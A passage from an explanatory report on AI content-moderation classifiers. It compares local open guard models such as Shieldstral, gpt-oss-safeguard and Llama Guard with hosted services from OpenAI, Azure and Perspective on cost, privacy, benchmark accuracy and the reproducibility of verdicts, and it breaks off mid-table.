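In the gpt-oss-safeguard rows, 80 per cent of the input is the same policy, sent a million times. Groq discounts repeated text by up to 50 per cent, which could cut its figure to $105. A longer policy would raise the cost in all three rows, while the content filters would cost the same. Groq's price dates from October 2025, and OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a listing on a marketplace for hosted models, still showed the same rates in 2026.

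The price also depends on location. *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists the content filters at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units in AWS's separate European Sovereign Cloud, or about €259 for the same million messages.

A local guard has no price per message, but the deployer pays for the machine whether or not anyone is using the chatbot. If a graphics processor rents for $1 an hour (an assumed figure), it costs $720 over a 30-day month. The local guard would then become cheaper than the 20-billion-parameter guard on Bedrock at about 6.5 million messages a month, and cheaper than AWS's content filters at 4.8 million. It would cost more than OpenAI's free endpoint at any volume. A deployer with a spare processor would spend less than $720 a month, but one that has to hire someone to maintain the system would spend much more.

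The endpoint is free, but its rate limits can make large jobs slow. A customer on the free tier, with 5,000 requests a day, would need 200 days to check a million messages. On the highest tier, which allows 500,000 tokens a minute, the same work would take less than seven hours.

Checking a message before it reaches the main model can also save money. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that if the guardrail blocks a user's message, the customer pays for the check but not for an answer from the main model. A local guard avoids the same model charge when it blocks a message meant for a paid model.

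### How the arrangements compare

| | Guard on the deployer's hardware | Open guard on another company's servers | Closed moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content goes | It stays with the deployer | To the host | To the provider |
| Who can notice patterns of abuse | The deployer, in its own traffic | The deployer, and the host if it keeps logs | The deployer, and the provider across its customers if it keeps logs |
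| Who updates the classifier | The deployer | The host, though the deployer can move elsewhere to keep an old version | The provider, sometimes automatically |
| Hardware | One consumer graphics processor for a three-billion-parameter model | None | None |
| Cost per million checks | The cost of the machine, spread over all checks | $105 to $270 in the example above | $0 to $150 in the example above |
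| Delay | Computing time | Computing time and a network trip | Computing time and, for a standalone service, a network trip |
| Outages | The deployer's own failures | The host's failures, with other hosts as a backup | The provider's failures, with no other source of the same model |

The privacy advantage of a local guard depends on where the main model runs. If both run on the deployer's machines, no message goes to an outside company. If the main model runs on OpenAI's or Google's servers, the messages go there anyway, and a local guard protects only the ones it blocks or redacts first. A deployer that runs its chatbot locally for privacy but adds a hosted moderation service sends every message to an outside company.

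Hosted services also differ in what data they keep. OpenAI does not train its models on content sent through its API unless the customer opts in. It stores no content or abuse-monitoring logs from the moderation endpoint, but by default it keeps logs from its text-generation endpoints for up to 30 days. The 30-day default therefore applies when a deployer asks for moderation scores as part of a generation request.

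This limits one of the main arguments for hosted services, that the provider can see abuse across many customers, because a provider can't study content it doesn't keep. Providers get that wider view mainly by monitoring the main models they host. For example, AWS keeps all traffic to two Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days to look for abuse, with a temporary exemption for some business customers.

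Network delay often matters less than the classifier's design. Microsoft estimates that each of its checks adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. An AI agent can have checks on the user's message, the tool call, the tool's response and the final answer, so a task with one tool call could take 200 to 400 milliseconds longer. Wherever it runs, a guard that writes out its reasoning takes longer per check than one that returns a single score. At Groq's advertised speed of about 1,000 tokens a second, writing the 200 tokens in the cost example takes a fifth of a second.

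Any moderation setup can fail, so the deployer has to decide in advance whether to block messages or let them through unchecked when it fails. On 6 June 2025, customers of OpenAI's classifier had more errors than usual for 90 minutes, according to OpenAI's incident notice, *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest* (2025). If moderation fails during a generation request, OpenAI's reply can contain an error in place of the scores. Software that checks only whether OpenAI flagged the content might treat the error as a clean result.

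### When each one makes sense

The case for a local guard is strongest when content must not leave the organisation. A hospital that runs its own chatbot on patient records gains little from a free moderation service that requires sending those records to another company. A local guard also works without an internet connection, and no provider can withdraw it, change its behaviour or refuse a request to loosen it. The customer who asked Microsoft for an exemption could have rewritten a local guard's policy the same day.

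Small models have made this practical for more organisations. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, notes that Shieldstral can run without a graphics processor if there are few messages to check, and argues that cost often decides whether a team checks every message or only a sample. ROOST develops open-source safety tools and so has an interest in this argument, but the argument holds at high volume, because extra messages cost almost nothing until the machine reaches capacity.

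A hosted service suits a small team that has no machine-learning staff and whose product already sends its text to an outside model. The team can add a check in an afternoon, without buying hardware or maintaining a model. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails, partly to counter new kinds of attack, although it advises customers to keep testing them. A team that runs a local guard has to learn about new attacks, find or train a better model, and install it. Many teams won't do this, and a local guard left without updates for two years may be worse than a hosted one that the team can't inspect.

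Local classifiers and hosted services can also be used together. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice tools, uses OpenAI's endpoint alongside its own in-house systems to check the content its products generate. A deployer worried about privacy could first run a local guard to remove personal details and block obvious violations, then send only the remaining text to a hosted service.

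## Are open guard models as accurate as hosted services?

In the direct tests with published figures, the better open guards catch far more harmful requests to chatbots than hosted moderation services do. They roughly match those services on hateful, sexual and violent content, which the services mainly target. However, the clearest figures may describe an older version of OpenAI's classifier, and many benchmark reports compare open guards only with one another. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the open guards released in 2026 with the current versions of all the main hosted services.

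### Open guards against each other

Mistral ran one of these comparisons for its release of Shieldstral. Its report, *Shieldstral*, covers 13 text benchmarks and three with images, and sets the model against ten other guards. All ten are open-weight, so the results say nothing about hosted services. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* lists the average F1 scores on text, here on a scale to 100:

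| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 on text |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 84.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 84.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | 4 billion | 83.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | 69.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 9 billion | 54.7 |

The top four guards score within two points of each other, although the largest has nearly seven times as many parameters as the smallest. On the benchmarks with images, Shieldstral averaged 83.8 and the next-best guard, OmniGuard, averaged 77.6.

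Mistral also tested how well the guards follow unfamiliar policies. It drew up 52 narrow categories whose names and boundaries differ from those in Shieldstral's training data. It then used the same kind of rewriting as in training to produce pairs of texts, one that broke a given policy and one that broke only a neighbouring policy. For example, if the policy covers deliberate physical harm, one text describes such harm and the other describes a kidnapping, which is harmful but calls for the answer "no". On this test gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1 and Nemotron 3.5 scored 91.8, both writing out their reasoning before answering, while Shieldstral scored 91.3.

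Shieldstral had some advantage because the test resembled its training examples. On a validation set of the same design, a version trained only on public data scored 61.1, and adding the rewritten examples raised the score to 84.4. Mistral attributes the gain to a general skill at telling policies apart. Some of it may come from familiarity with the test's format, even though Mistral used different language models to write the final test set.

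### OpenAI's published and internal classifiers

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives more direct evidence on whether a company's published guard is as good as its internal one. It compares the two published models with Safety Reasoner, a classifier that OpenAI uses internally, and with gpt-5-thinking, a general model. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model got every policy right.

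| Model | All policies correct | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 dataset | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general, open) | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The scores in the first column look poor because the scoring is strict. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 59 per cent of the time.

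On the two public datasets, the internal model has almost no lead. OpenAI calls the difference on its 2022 set statistically insignificant, and the gap on ToxicChat is two points or less. On the harder test, the internal model is about six points ahead of the larger published one. A deployer who saw only the public datasets would conclude that the published models match OpenAI's own tool. But the harder test uses OpenAI's own policies and labels, so a deployer with simpler rules may never notice the difference.

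The published guards did at least as well as gpt-5-thinking on the hardest test, despite being much smaller. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. These tests did not include OpenAI's free moderation endpoint, the service most outside developers would consider instead.

### Direct tests against hosted services

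The most detailed figures come from Choi and colleagues, who built the specialist guard ExpGuard at the Korean university KAIST and the bank KakaoBank. They tested OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety alongside open guards. The table gives F1 scores for judging users' prompts. WildGuard is a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, and HarmBench is a set of requests for harmful help.

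| Classifier | OpenAI's 2022 set | ToxicChat | HarmBench | Average of six public sets | Finance, medicine and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation (hosted) | 79.0 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 36.7 | 0.5 |
| Azure (hosted) | 80.6 | 57.6 | 5.3 | 48.1 | 14.1 |
| Perspective (hosted) | 70.5 | 28.5 | 9.6 | 32.3 | 0.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (open) | 79.2 | 67.0 | 59.8 | 68.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (open) | 79.1 | 53.7 | 98.9 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
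| WildGuard 7B (open) | 72.0 | 70.7 | 98.7 | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| ExpGuard 7B (open) | 77.3 | 74.7 | 99.2 | 85.7 | 93.3 |

On OpenAI's dataset, which covers the kinds of content that the hosted services target, Azure scores highest and OpenAI's service matches Llama Guard 3. The hosted services' scores drop sharply on HarmBench, and much of the drop comes from the subject matter. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, counted 297 of HarmBench's 400 entries as copyright, cybercrime, other illegal activity or misinformation. Azure's service has no category for most of these. The requests it fails to block still reach the deployer's chatbot, but its low score doesn't mean that it is bad at detecting hate speech.

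Choi and colleagues cite OpenAI's paper on its older classifier for the OpenAI row, so the figures may not describe omni-moderation, which replaced it and added the "illicit" category. It also looks odd that OpenAI's service scored 84.1 on the answers in the second version of NVIDIA's Aegis test set, the best of any classifier, but only 36.2 on the prompts. The test should be rerun before anyone relies on either number.

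For the current endpoint, OpenAI publishes AUPRC scores by category, ranging from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content, with 0.75 for illicit advice. These scores date from the model's release, and OpenAI notes that they do not cover newer datasets or models. They can't be compared with the F1 scores above because the measure and the test data both differ. OpenAI was still offering the same 2024 model in June 2026, so any test of omni-moderation since its launch still applies.

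Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ran one such test in 2026 in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compared omni-moderation, the only hosted moderation service in the test, with open guards including Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4, Nemotron 3.5 and both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, on the same 7,232 prompts. This is the closest thing to a current direct comparison, but it shows the scores in charts without a table of figures, and it didn't test chatbot answers. The firm advises that no guard is best for every product, because some block more harmless content and others miss more harm.

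Both open and hosted classifiers get worse outside English. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on seven Southeast Asian languages, using material that native speakers wrote or checked. On average, AUPRC was 5.4 to 6.1 points lower than on the English versions. On general topics, Llama Guard 4 scored 92.6 in English and 84.6 in the local languages. On requests to write content that breaks local norms, it scored 46.0 and 32.4. A deployer in Thailand or Myanmar can therefore learn little from an English benchmark about how well either kind of classifier will work there.

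### General models as moderators

Some deployers give a general chat model a moderation policy instead of using a guard model. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on posts from the social network Bluesky, comparing three open-weight models with four closed ones (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4). None is a guard model. Each model received Bluesky's definition of rude, intolerant or threatening posts and had to answer yes or no to whether a post fit it.

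The open models caught 81 to 97 per cent of the violating posts and passed 91 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones. The closed models caught 72 to 98 per cent and passed 93 to 99 per cent. On rude posts, the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators 84 to 91 per cent of the time, about as often as human judges agreed with each other. Each open model fits on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

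Chou and colleagues made two scoring choices that affect the comparison. When Microsoft's or Google's own filters blocked a post before the closed model could judge it, they counted the block as a "yes". They also dropped posts on which an open model wrote past its length limit, which may slightly inflate the open models' scores. The posts were all short, public and in English, so the result does not extend to conversations with a chatbot.

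### Specialist fields

General guards do worse when recognizing the harm takes professional knowledge. One prompt from Choi and colleagues is a request for "methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to hide risk. A guard that doesn't recognize the term has no basis for flagging the prompt.

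Their test set has 2,275 items of this kind from finance, medicine and law. The last column of the table above gives the results for prompts. The hosted services scored between 0.3 and 14.1, and Llama Guard 3 scored 71.1. ShieldGemma, also an open guard, scored only 17.3, so publishing a model's weights does not prevent this problem. ShieldGemma and Azure both cover four broad kinds of harm, and neither has a category for financial deception or bad medical advice.

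ExpGuard's own score of 93.3 likely overstates its accuracy. GPT-4o wrote the specialist prompts for both the training and test sets, starting from terms on Wikipedia. Three other language models supplied the labels, and human experts checked only the finance items. Some labels are debatable. For example, one question about arbitrage betting (placing bets with several bookmakers to guarantee a profit) is labeled harmful because many betting platforms forbid the practice, although it is often legal.

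Specialist training still seems to help, mainly on prompts. When Choi and colleagues left the specialist examples out of the training data, ExpGuard's score on prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's 84.4. Its score on answers barely changed, from 92.7 to 92.0, so its lead over WildGuard, which scored 77.4 on answers, must come from something else in the training.

### Sequences of agent actions

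An AI agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary. It might read a customer file, open an email and send the file to an address in the email. A guard trained on chat messages learns to detect harmful text, and none of these steps contains any.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, measured the effect on three sets of recorded agent sessions. The table gives averages across the three.

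| Model | Kind | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed general model | 83.0% | 84.4 |
| StepGuard (4 billion parameters) | Open agent guard | 83.0% | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | Open general model | 82.1% | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Open general model | 70.5% | 63.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Open general guard | 54.7% | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Open general guard | 46.5% | 15.7 |

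Qwen3Guard, which nearly ties for first on Mistral's text benchmarks, does far worse here than an ordinary chat model half its size. Its F1 is low and its accuracy is about 50 per cent because it labels most sessions safe, including the unsafe ones. StepGuard ties with GPT-5.4 on accuracy, but its training data followed the tools and risk types of one of the three test sets. Its clearest lead is on that set, with 71.2 per cent accuracy against 65.9.

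Zheng and colleagues also tested single actions before the agent carries them out. Qwen3Guard's F1 was zero on one test set, but on another Llama Guard 3 scored 82.3, above GPT-5.4's 76.4. The results probably differed because the second set contains more tasks in which the user openly asks for something harmful, which chat guards can detect.

The weakness comes mainly from training. *BraveGuard* (2026) trained the same Qwen3Guard model further on agent sessions, which raised its F1 on a 500-session test from 19.5 to 86.1. Deployers can do this further training only if the guard is open.

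Closed general models also have trouble judging agents' actions. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test of guards for agents that operate a computer, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, judged 79.9 per cent of individual actions correctly. On actions from tasks with extra safety constraints, no model scored above 0.48 on F1 averaged over the possible labels. Neither study reports a score for a hosted moderation service, so their results don't show whether one would beat an open chat guard at this work.

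### Why the averages disagree

The same guard can score very differently on different benchmarks. Mistral measured an average F1 of 84.9 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, while Harsh and colleagues at the AI company Domyn measured 38.0 and found that it missed 75 per cent of unsafe content. They tested 14 open guards on 79,331 items and ranked them by recall. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first, at 84 per cent.

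Much of the difference comes from the labels. Harsh and colleagues took about 85 per cent of their benchmark's items from a collection of web text that Perspective had scored for toxicity, and counted an item as unsafe if any of seven scores was above 0.5. The benchmark therefore largely measures how often a guard agrees with Perspective, which gave "life's a bitch" a very high score. gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 9 per cent of the items labelled as profanity, which is the right result under a policy that allows swearing. Labels can't explain everything, since the model also caught only 37 per cent of the violent items.

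The share of unsafe items also affects the results. In this benchmark it is 54.7 per cent, so a classifier that flagged everything would have a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 70.7. It would rank first on recall and beat eight of the 14 guards on F1.

Testers also have to decide how to read each guard's output. Qwen3Guard can label content "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have cut Qwen3Guard's recall from 84 to 47 per cent and dropped the guard from first place to tenth. Mistral averaged the scores from the two readings, and *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards for Taiwanese users, reported them separately.

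With gpt-oss-safeguard, the tester has to supply the policy. *TWGuard* used the categories from Llama Guard's prompt, while Artificial Analysis wrote its own policy, with exceptions for news, fiction and education. Each score therefore depends partly on how well the policy is written and how closely it fits the test labels.

Hosted services' harm categories need more matching before their accuracy can be compared. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which describes a test set for Singapore, matched the categories of 11 guardrails to a single list by hand. Azure has no category for general misconduct, while Google's "Dangerous Content" and AWS's "Misconduct" both map to one. A single average over all harms therefore penalises Azure for a category it doesn't offer. Averages penalise open guards in the same way. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that ShieldGemma, which covers four harm types, missed most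 of the harms in BeaverTails. In that study, dedicated guards gave fewer false alarms than general models on identical items, but several missed more of the harms outside their documented coverage.

A guard can score higher on test data that resembles its training data. BeaverDam, a classifier from the team behind BeaverTails, had the best F1 on that dataset in Choi and colleagues' tests, 89.9, but only 58.4 on HarmBench's answers. Mistral kept all its test items out of Shieldstral's training data, which prevents memorisation, but a model can still learn how a dataset is labelled from its other items. Outsiders can't check for overlap when a guard's training data is unpublished.

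Testers can also inflate a guard's F1 by trying every threshold on the test set and reporting the best result, which is higher than a deployer would get with a threshold chosen in advance. AUPRC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it puts services that return only a few risk levels at a disadvantage. Tasawong and colleagues had to convert ratings such as low, medium and high into numbers, which gives a hosted service far fewer possible thresholds than a guard with a continuous score.

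Artificial Analysis chose to weight its three datasets equally when averaging, to keep the largest from dominating. Each of the 450 prompts in its smallest set therefore counts about 11 times as much as each of the 5,083 from ToxicChat.

According to its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla's guardrail library ranks two scores together only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and test code. It would therefore not rank gpt-oss-safeguard's two F1 scores, 84.9 and 38.0, together. The library also marks scores from guards that trained on the test data. A deployer choosing between an open guard and a hosted service would learn more from testing both on a few hundred of its own messages, labelled under its own policy, than from comparing published scores.

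## Can a classifier's results be reproduced?

A deployer who tests two classifiers on its own messages will probably want to repeat the test a year later to see whether either has become worse. A researcher who publishes a toxicity figure expects others to be able to check it. Both need the same text to get the same verdict, but often it doesn't. The provider of a hosted service can change or withdraw the classifier. Anyone who downloads an open-weight classifier can keep it indefinitely, but its verdicts also depend on the instructions, settings and software used with it.

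Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, distinguish three things that a repeated study may reproduce: the values (the numbers), the findings (such as one chatbot being less toxic than another) and the conclusions people draw. Small changes in the numbers often don't affect the findings. But scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-scoring tool, changed enough to alter the findings.

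### Perspective's changing scores

Perspective opened in 2017 and became the standard tool for measuring toxicity in research. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it against other classifiers, 61 used it to grade the output of language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. Perspective was free, covered 18 languages and answered in about a tenth of a second. Once the main benchmarks relied on it, new studies also had to use it for their results to be comparable with earlier ones.

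Those results were less comparable than they looked, because Jigsaw kept retraining the model. Retraining was reasonable, since slurs and coded insults change, but Jigsaw gave users no version number or changelog. It announced updates only in an online group, which it said could not cover every change. Scores from different months could therefore come from different models, and nothing in the replies would show it. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omitted.

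Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect of the retraining by sending old texts through Perspective again. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences, each split into a prompt for a language model to continue and the original continuation. Its creators had picked the sentences in 2020 so that a quarter fell into each band of Perspective's scores. In February 2023 the same sentences scored very differently:

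| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The scores for the prompts alone changed as much. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a net fall of 49 per cent, but the two counts give 46 per cent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

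They then rescored the stored answers of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used Stanford benchmark that was less than six months old. On its main toxicity measure, the share of answers that Perspective labeled toxic, 13 models got a new value and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when its score went from 0.107 to 0.090. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places with its score unchanged at 0.101, because others had moved past it. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so someone picking the safest model would have chosen much the same one, but a comparison of two models in the middle of the table could have been wrong.

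The problem was worse for research on making models less toxic, because those papers often copied competing methods' scores from earlier papers. One method, UDDIA, had a published worst-case toxicity of 33.2 per cent (the highest score among 25 answers to each prompt, averaged over the prompts). A few months later, the same answers scored 23.6 per cent. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. When they also rescored the competing methods, UDDIA looked worse relative to them than it had in its own paper.

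Nobody will be able to do this kind of check after 2026. Jigsaw announced in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026 and that the company will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw's reasons are that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Benchmarks with Perspective labels, including the one that Harsh and colleagues used to rank open guards, will keep those labels, but no one will be able to relabel the texts with the same tool.

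To preserve what they could of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues sent it 6.16 million texts from 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and got scores for 5,897,618 of them. Most failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each text they published six scores (toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat) and the time of the request, which is the closest substitute for a version number. They left out the texts for privacy and licensing reasons, so users have to get them from the original datasets, where some may no longer be available.

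The archive records Perspective's scores only from the summer of 2026. Researchers can use it as a baseline for a replacement tool, but they cannot use it to recover the models behind the 2020 or 2023 scores or to score new text. They will have no valid way to compare next year's chatbot with a published Perspective result unless Jigsaw releases the model. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release both the model and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled its training data.

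### What a dated snapshot secures

Many researchers will turn to OpenAI's free moderation endpoint instead. Hartmann and colleagues warn that it recreates the same dependence, because users reach it through an alias, "omni-moderation-latest", and the model behind that name may change. An alias points to whichever version the provider currently prefers.

OpenAI also lists a snapshot, a dated version that it promises not to change, called "omni-moderation-2024-09-26". A careful user can request it, so the criticism is too strong as it stands. Few users will think to do this, because the code examples in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide all use the alias. The guide's sample reply also gives the alias as the model name, so anyone who saves replies in that form has no record of which version produced them. This probably makes no difference now, because only one snapshot is listed, but it will matter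 when OpenAI upgrades the model, as it plans to.

The snapshot protects a study, or a deployer's thresholds, from an unnoticed upgrade. But outsiders can't use it to confirm that the model is unchanged, it doesn't cover the software and hardware that OpenAI runs the model on, and it lasts only as long as OpenAI offers it.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company gave notice on 28 April 2025 that it would shut down its older text-moderation models, and did so on 27 October 2025. They included the numbered version "text-moderation-007", so researchers who had used it instead of the alias lost access on the same day as everyone else. OpenAI recommended omni-moderation as the replacement, but that model has extra harm categories and recalibrated scores, so a threshold of 0.4 on the old model has no fixed equivalent on the new one.

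OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal. In mid-November 2026 OpenAI did not list omni-moderation among its upcoming shutdowns, although it will withdraw two versions of GPT-4o itself in January 2027. Software can check for a shutdown date automatically. Six months is enough time for a deployer to test a replacement, but the notice doesn't help a reader who wants to check a paper from three years earlier.

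A hosted classifier can be quite stable while it remains available. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, sent the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's endpoint every week in the summer of 2025 and found that its verdicts stayed constant between published updates. They also sent the older text-moderation model some inputs that other researchers had recorded in July 2024, and got matching results a year later. The chat models in the same study did change without notice. For instance, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent within two weeks.

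Even the endpoint gave 92 pages, or about 3 per cent, different verdicts at different times. Those collections include results from the older model, so the switch between models probably accounts for most or all of the changes. Anyone could have repeated that comparison until October 2025, but it is no longer possible.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

A downloaded guard can be pinned to an exact revision, so a later run loads the same parameters even if the developer has since uploaded new ones. The calculation from text to verdict is only arithmetic, so it should give the same result every time with the same inputs, software and machine.

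People usually change something when they repeat a study, often without knowing it. The most obvious example is the wording of the policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an AI agent tries to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms of service. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, acting as the judge, called this unsafe under a policy that used "must not" and safe when the researchers replaced those words with "is prohibited from". A single flipped verdict doesn't show how common the effect is. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that a judge introduced as a "seasoned content safety specialist" consistently reported more harmful answers than one introduced as a "senior AI safety evaluator". The experiment had no correct labels to compare with, so it doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

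The layout of the request also affects the results. *Safety-Flag* gave general models a policy and two lettered options, flag or don't flag, and then swapped the letters. In a separate run, it reworded the policy and kept the letters in place. The table gives the share of harmless items that each model wrongly flagged on XSTest, a benchmark with many innocent questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Policy reworded |
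|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 33% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34% | 14% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 16% | 24% |

Llama's result depends more on the layout than on anything else, so no one could reproduce the 97 per cent without the exact prompt. Some specially trained guards are much steadier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) ran five guards with seven prompt templates each, most of them written for other guards. Accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard-8B and 1.2 points for IBM's Granite Guardian, but by 20.7 points for the smallest ShieldGemma.

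The threshold is the easiest of these choices to report, but researchers often leave it out. Hartmann and colleagues found that studies using Perspective set thresholds such as 0.5 or 0.7, frequently without stating which. The RealToxicityPrompts paper defines a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more, but the accompanying code requires a score above 0.5.

Numerical precision is the number of bits that the computer uses for each parameter. People often reduce it, a process called quantisation, to fit a model on a cheaper machine. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared five general models before and after quantisation on tests of reasoning, and accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points. But average accuracy can stay stable even when individual answers change, because some may become correct while others become incorrect.

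### Serving software and hosts

An inference engine, or backend, is the program that loads and runs a model. About 200 exist. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on five popular engines and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, precision and graphics processor the same. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero, so the model always picked the most probable word. On one set of school maths problems, the same model scored 78.5 per cent on the reference program and 61.9 per cent on the engine Ollama.

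Most of the largest gaps came from hidden default settings. Ollama added an extra start marker to the prompt even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and removing the marker raised Llama 3.1 8B's maths score by 8.3 points. Ollama also applied a penalty for repeating words, which disrupts step-by-step reasoning, and turning it off raised the worst-affected model's score by 11.7 points. A user who knows about these defaults can correct them.

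Rounding is harder to control. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds each 0.4 to 100 in turn, it rounds back to 100 both times. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Engines split up and reorder billions of such sums to run faster. When two candidate words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the text after it may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces similar differences to the number of texts processed together and to the number and type of graphics processors.

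Total scores understate how much individual answers change. In the example above, Ollama and the reference program disagreed on 27 per cent of the maths problems, though their accuracy differed by only 16.6 points. The five models still ranked in the same order as on the reference program in 19 of 20 comparisons, and the exception involved two models with nearly equal scores. Scores also varied much less between repeated runs on one engine than between engines. Ollama and another engine, SGLang, repeated their maths, science and coding scores exactly in all twelve runs, while vLLM's varied by up to 2.6 points on a science test of 198 questions.

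These experiments used general models that write long answers, and a guard that returns a single score has far fewer chances to diverge. Pape and colleagues found that most engines reproduced the logarithm of a word's probability to within about 0.01 of the reference. If that holds for a guard like Shieldstral, a score of 0.500 would typically land between 0.495 and 0.505, and only texts already very close to the threshold would get a different verdict. An extra start marker could have a bigger effect, because it changes the input. Guards that write out their reasoning first, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, are more likely to diverge, since the reasoning models in the experiment diverged earliest.

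When a model runs on another company's servers, its results can change for reasons the user can't see. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight open-weight models label sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence at temperature zero. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passes each one to one of many hosting companies. Depending on the model, 26 to 92 per cent of the sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts, so staying with one host would not have solved the problem. On the researchers' own hardware, the same task was perfectly repeatable.

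Manifesto sentences differ from moderation requests, and many are ideologically ambiguous, which makes label changes more likely. But the result still limits how much open weights help reproducibility. OpenRouter also offers gpt-oss-safeguard, and a deployer who uses it there may get verdicts that no one can reproduce, even though the weights are public.

### A record that others could repeat

Researchers often don't report the software they used to run a model. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 recent conference papers that ran open-weight models locally. Of the 2,257 that shared no code, 36 per cent named the inference engine. Almost a third of the code repositories they could inspect did not specify the software versions needed to run them.

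The table shows what a fuller record might contain for an invented study that checks 2,000 public comments with both Llama Guard 3, run on the researchers' own machine, and OpenAI's endpoint. The table combines advice from Pape and colleagues and from Pozzobon and colleagues.

| Item | Llama Guard 3 8B, run locally | OpenAI's endpoint |
|---|---|---|
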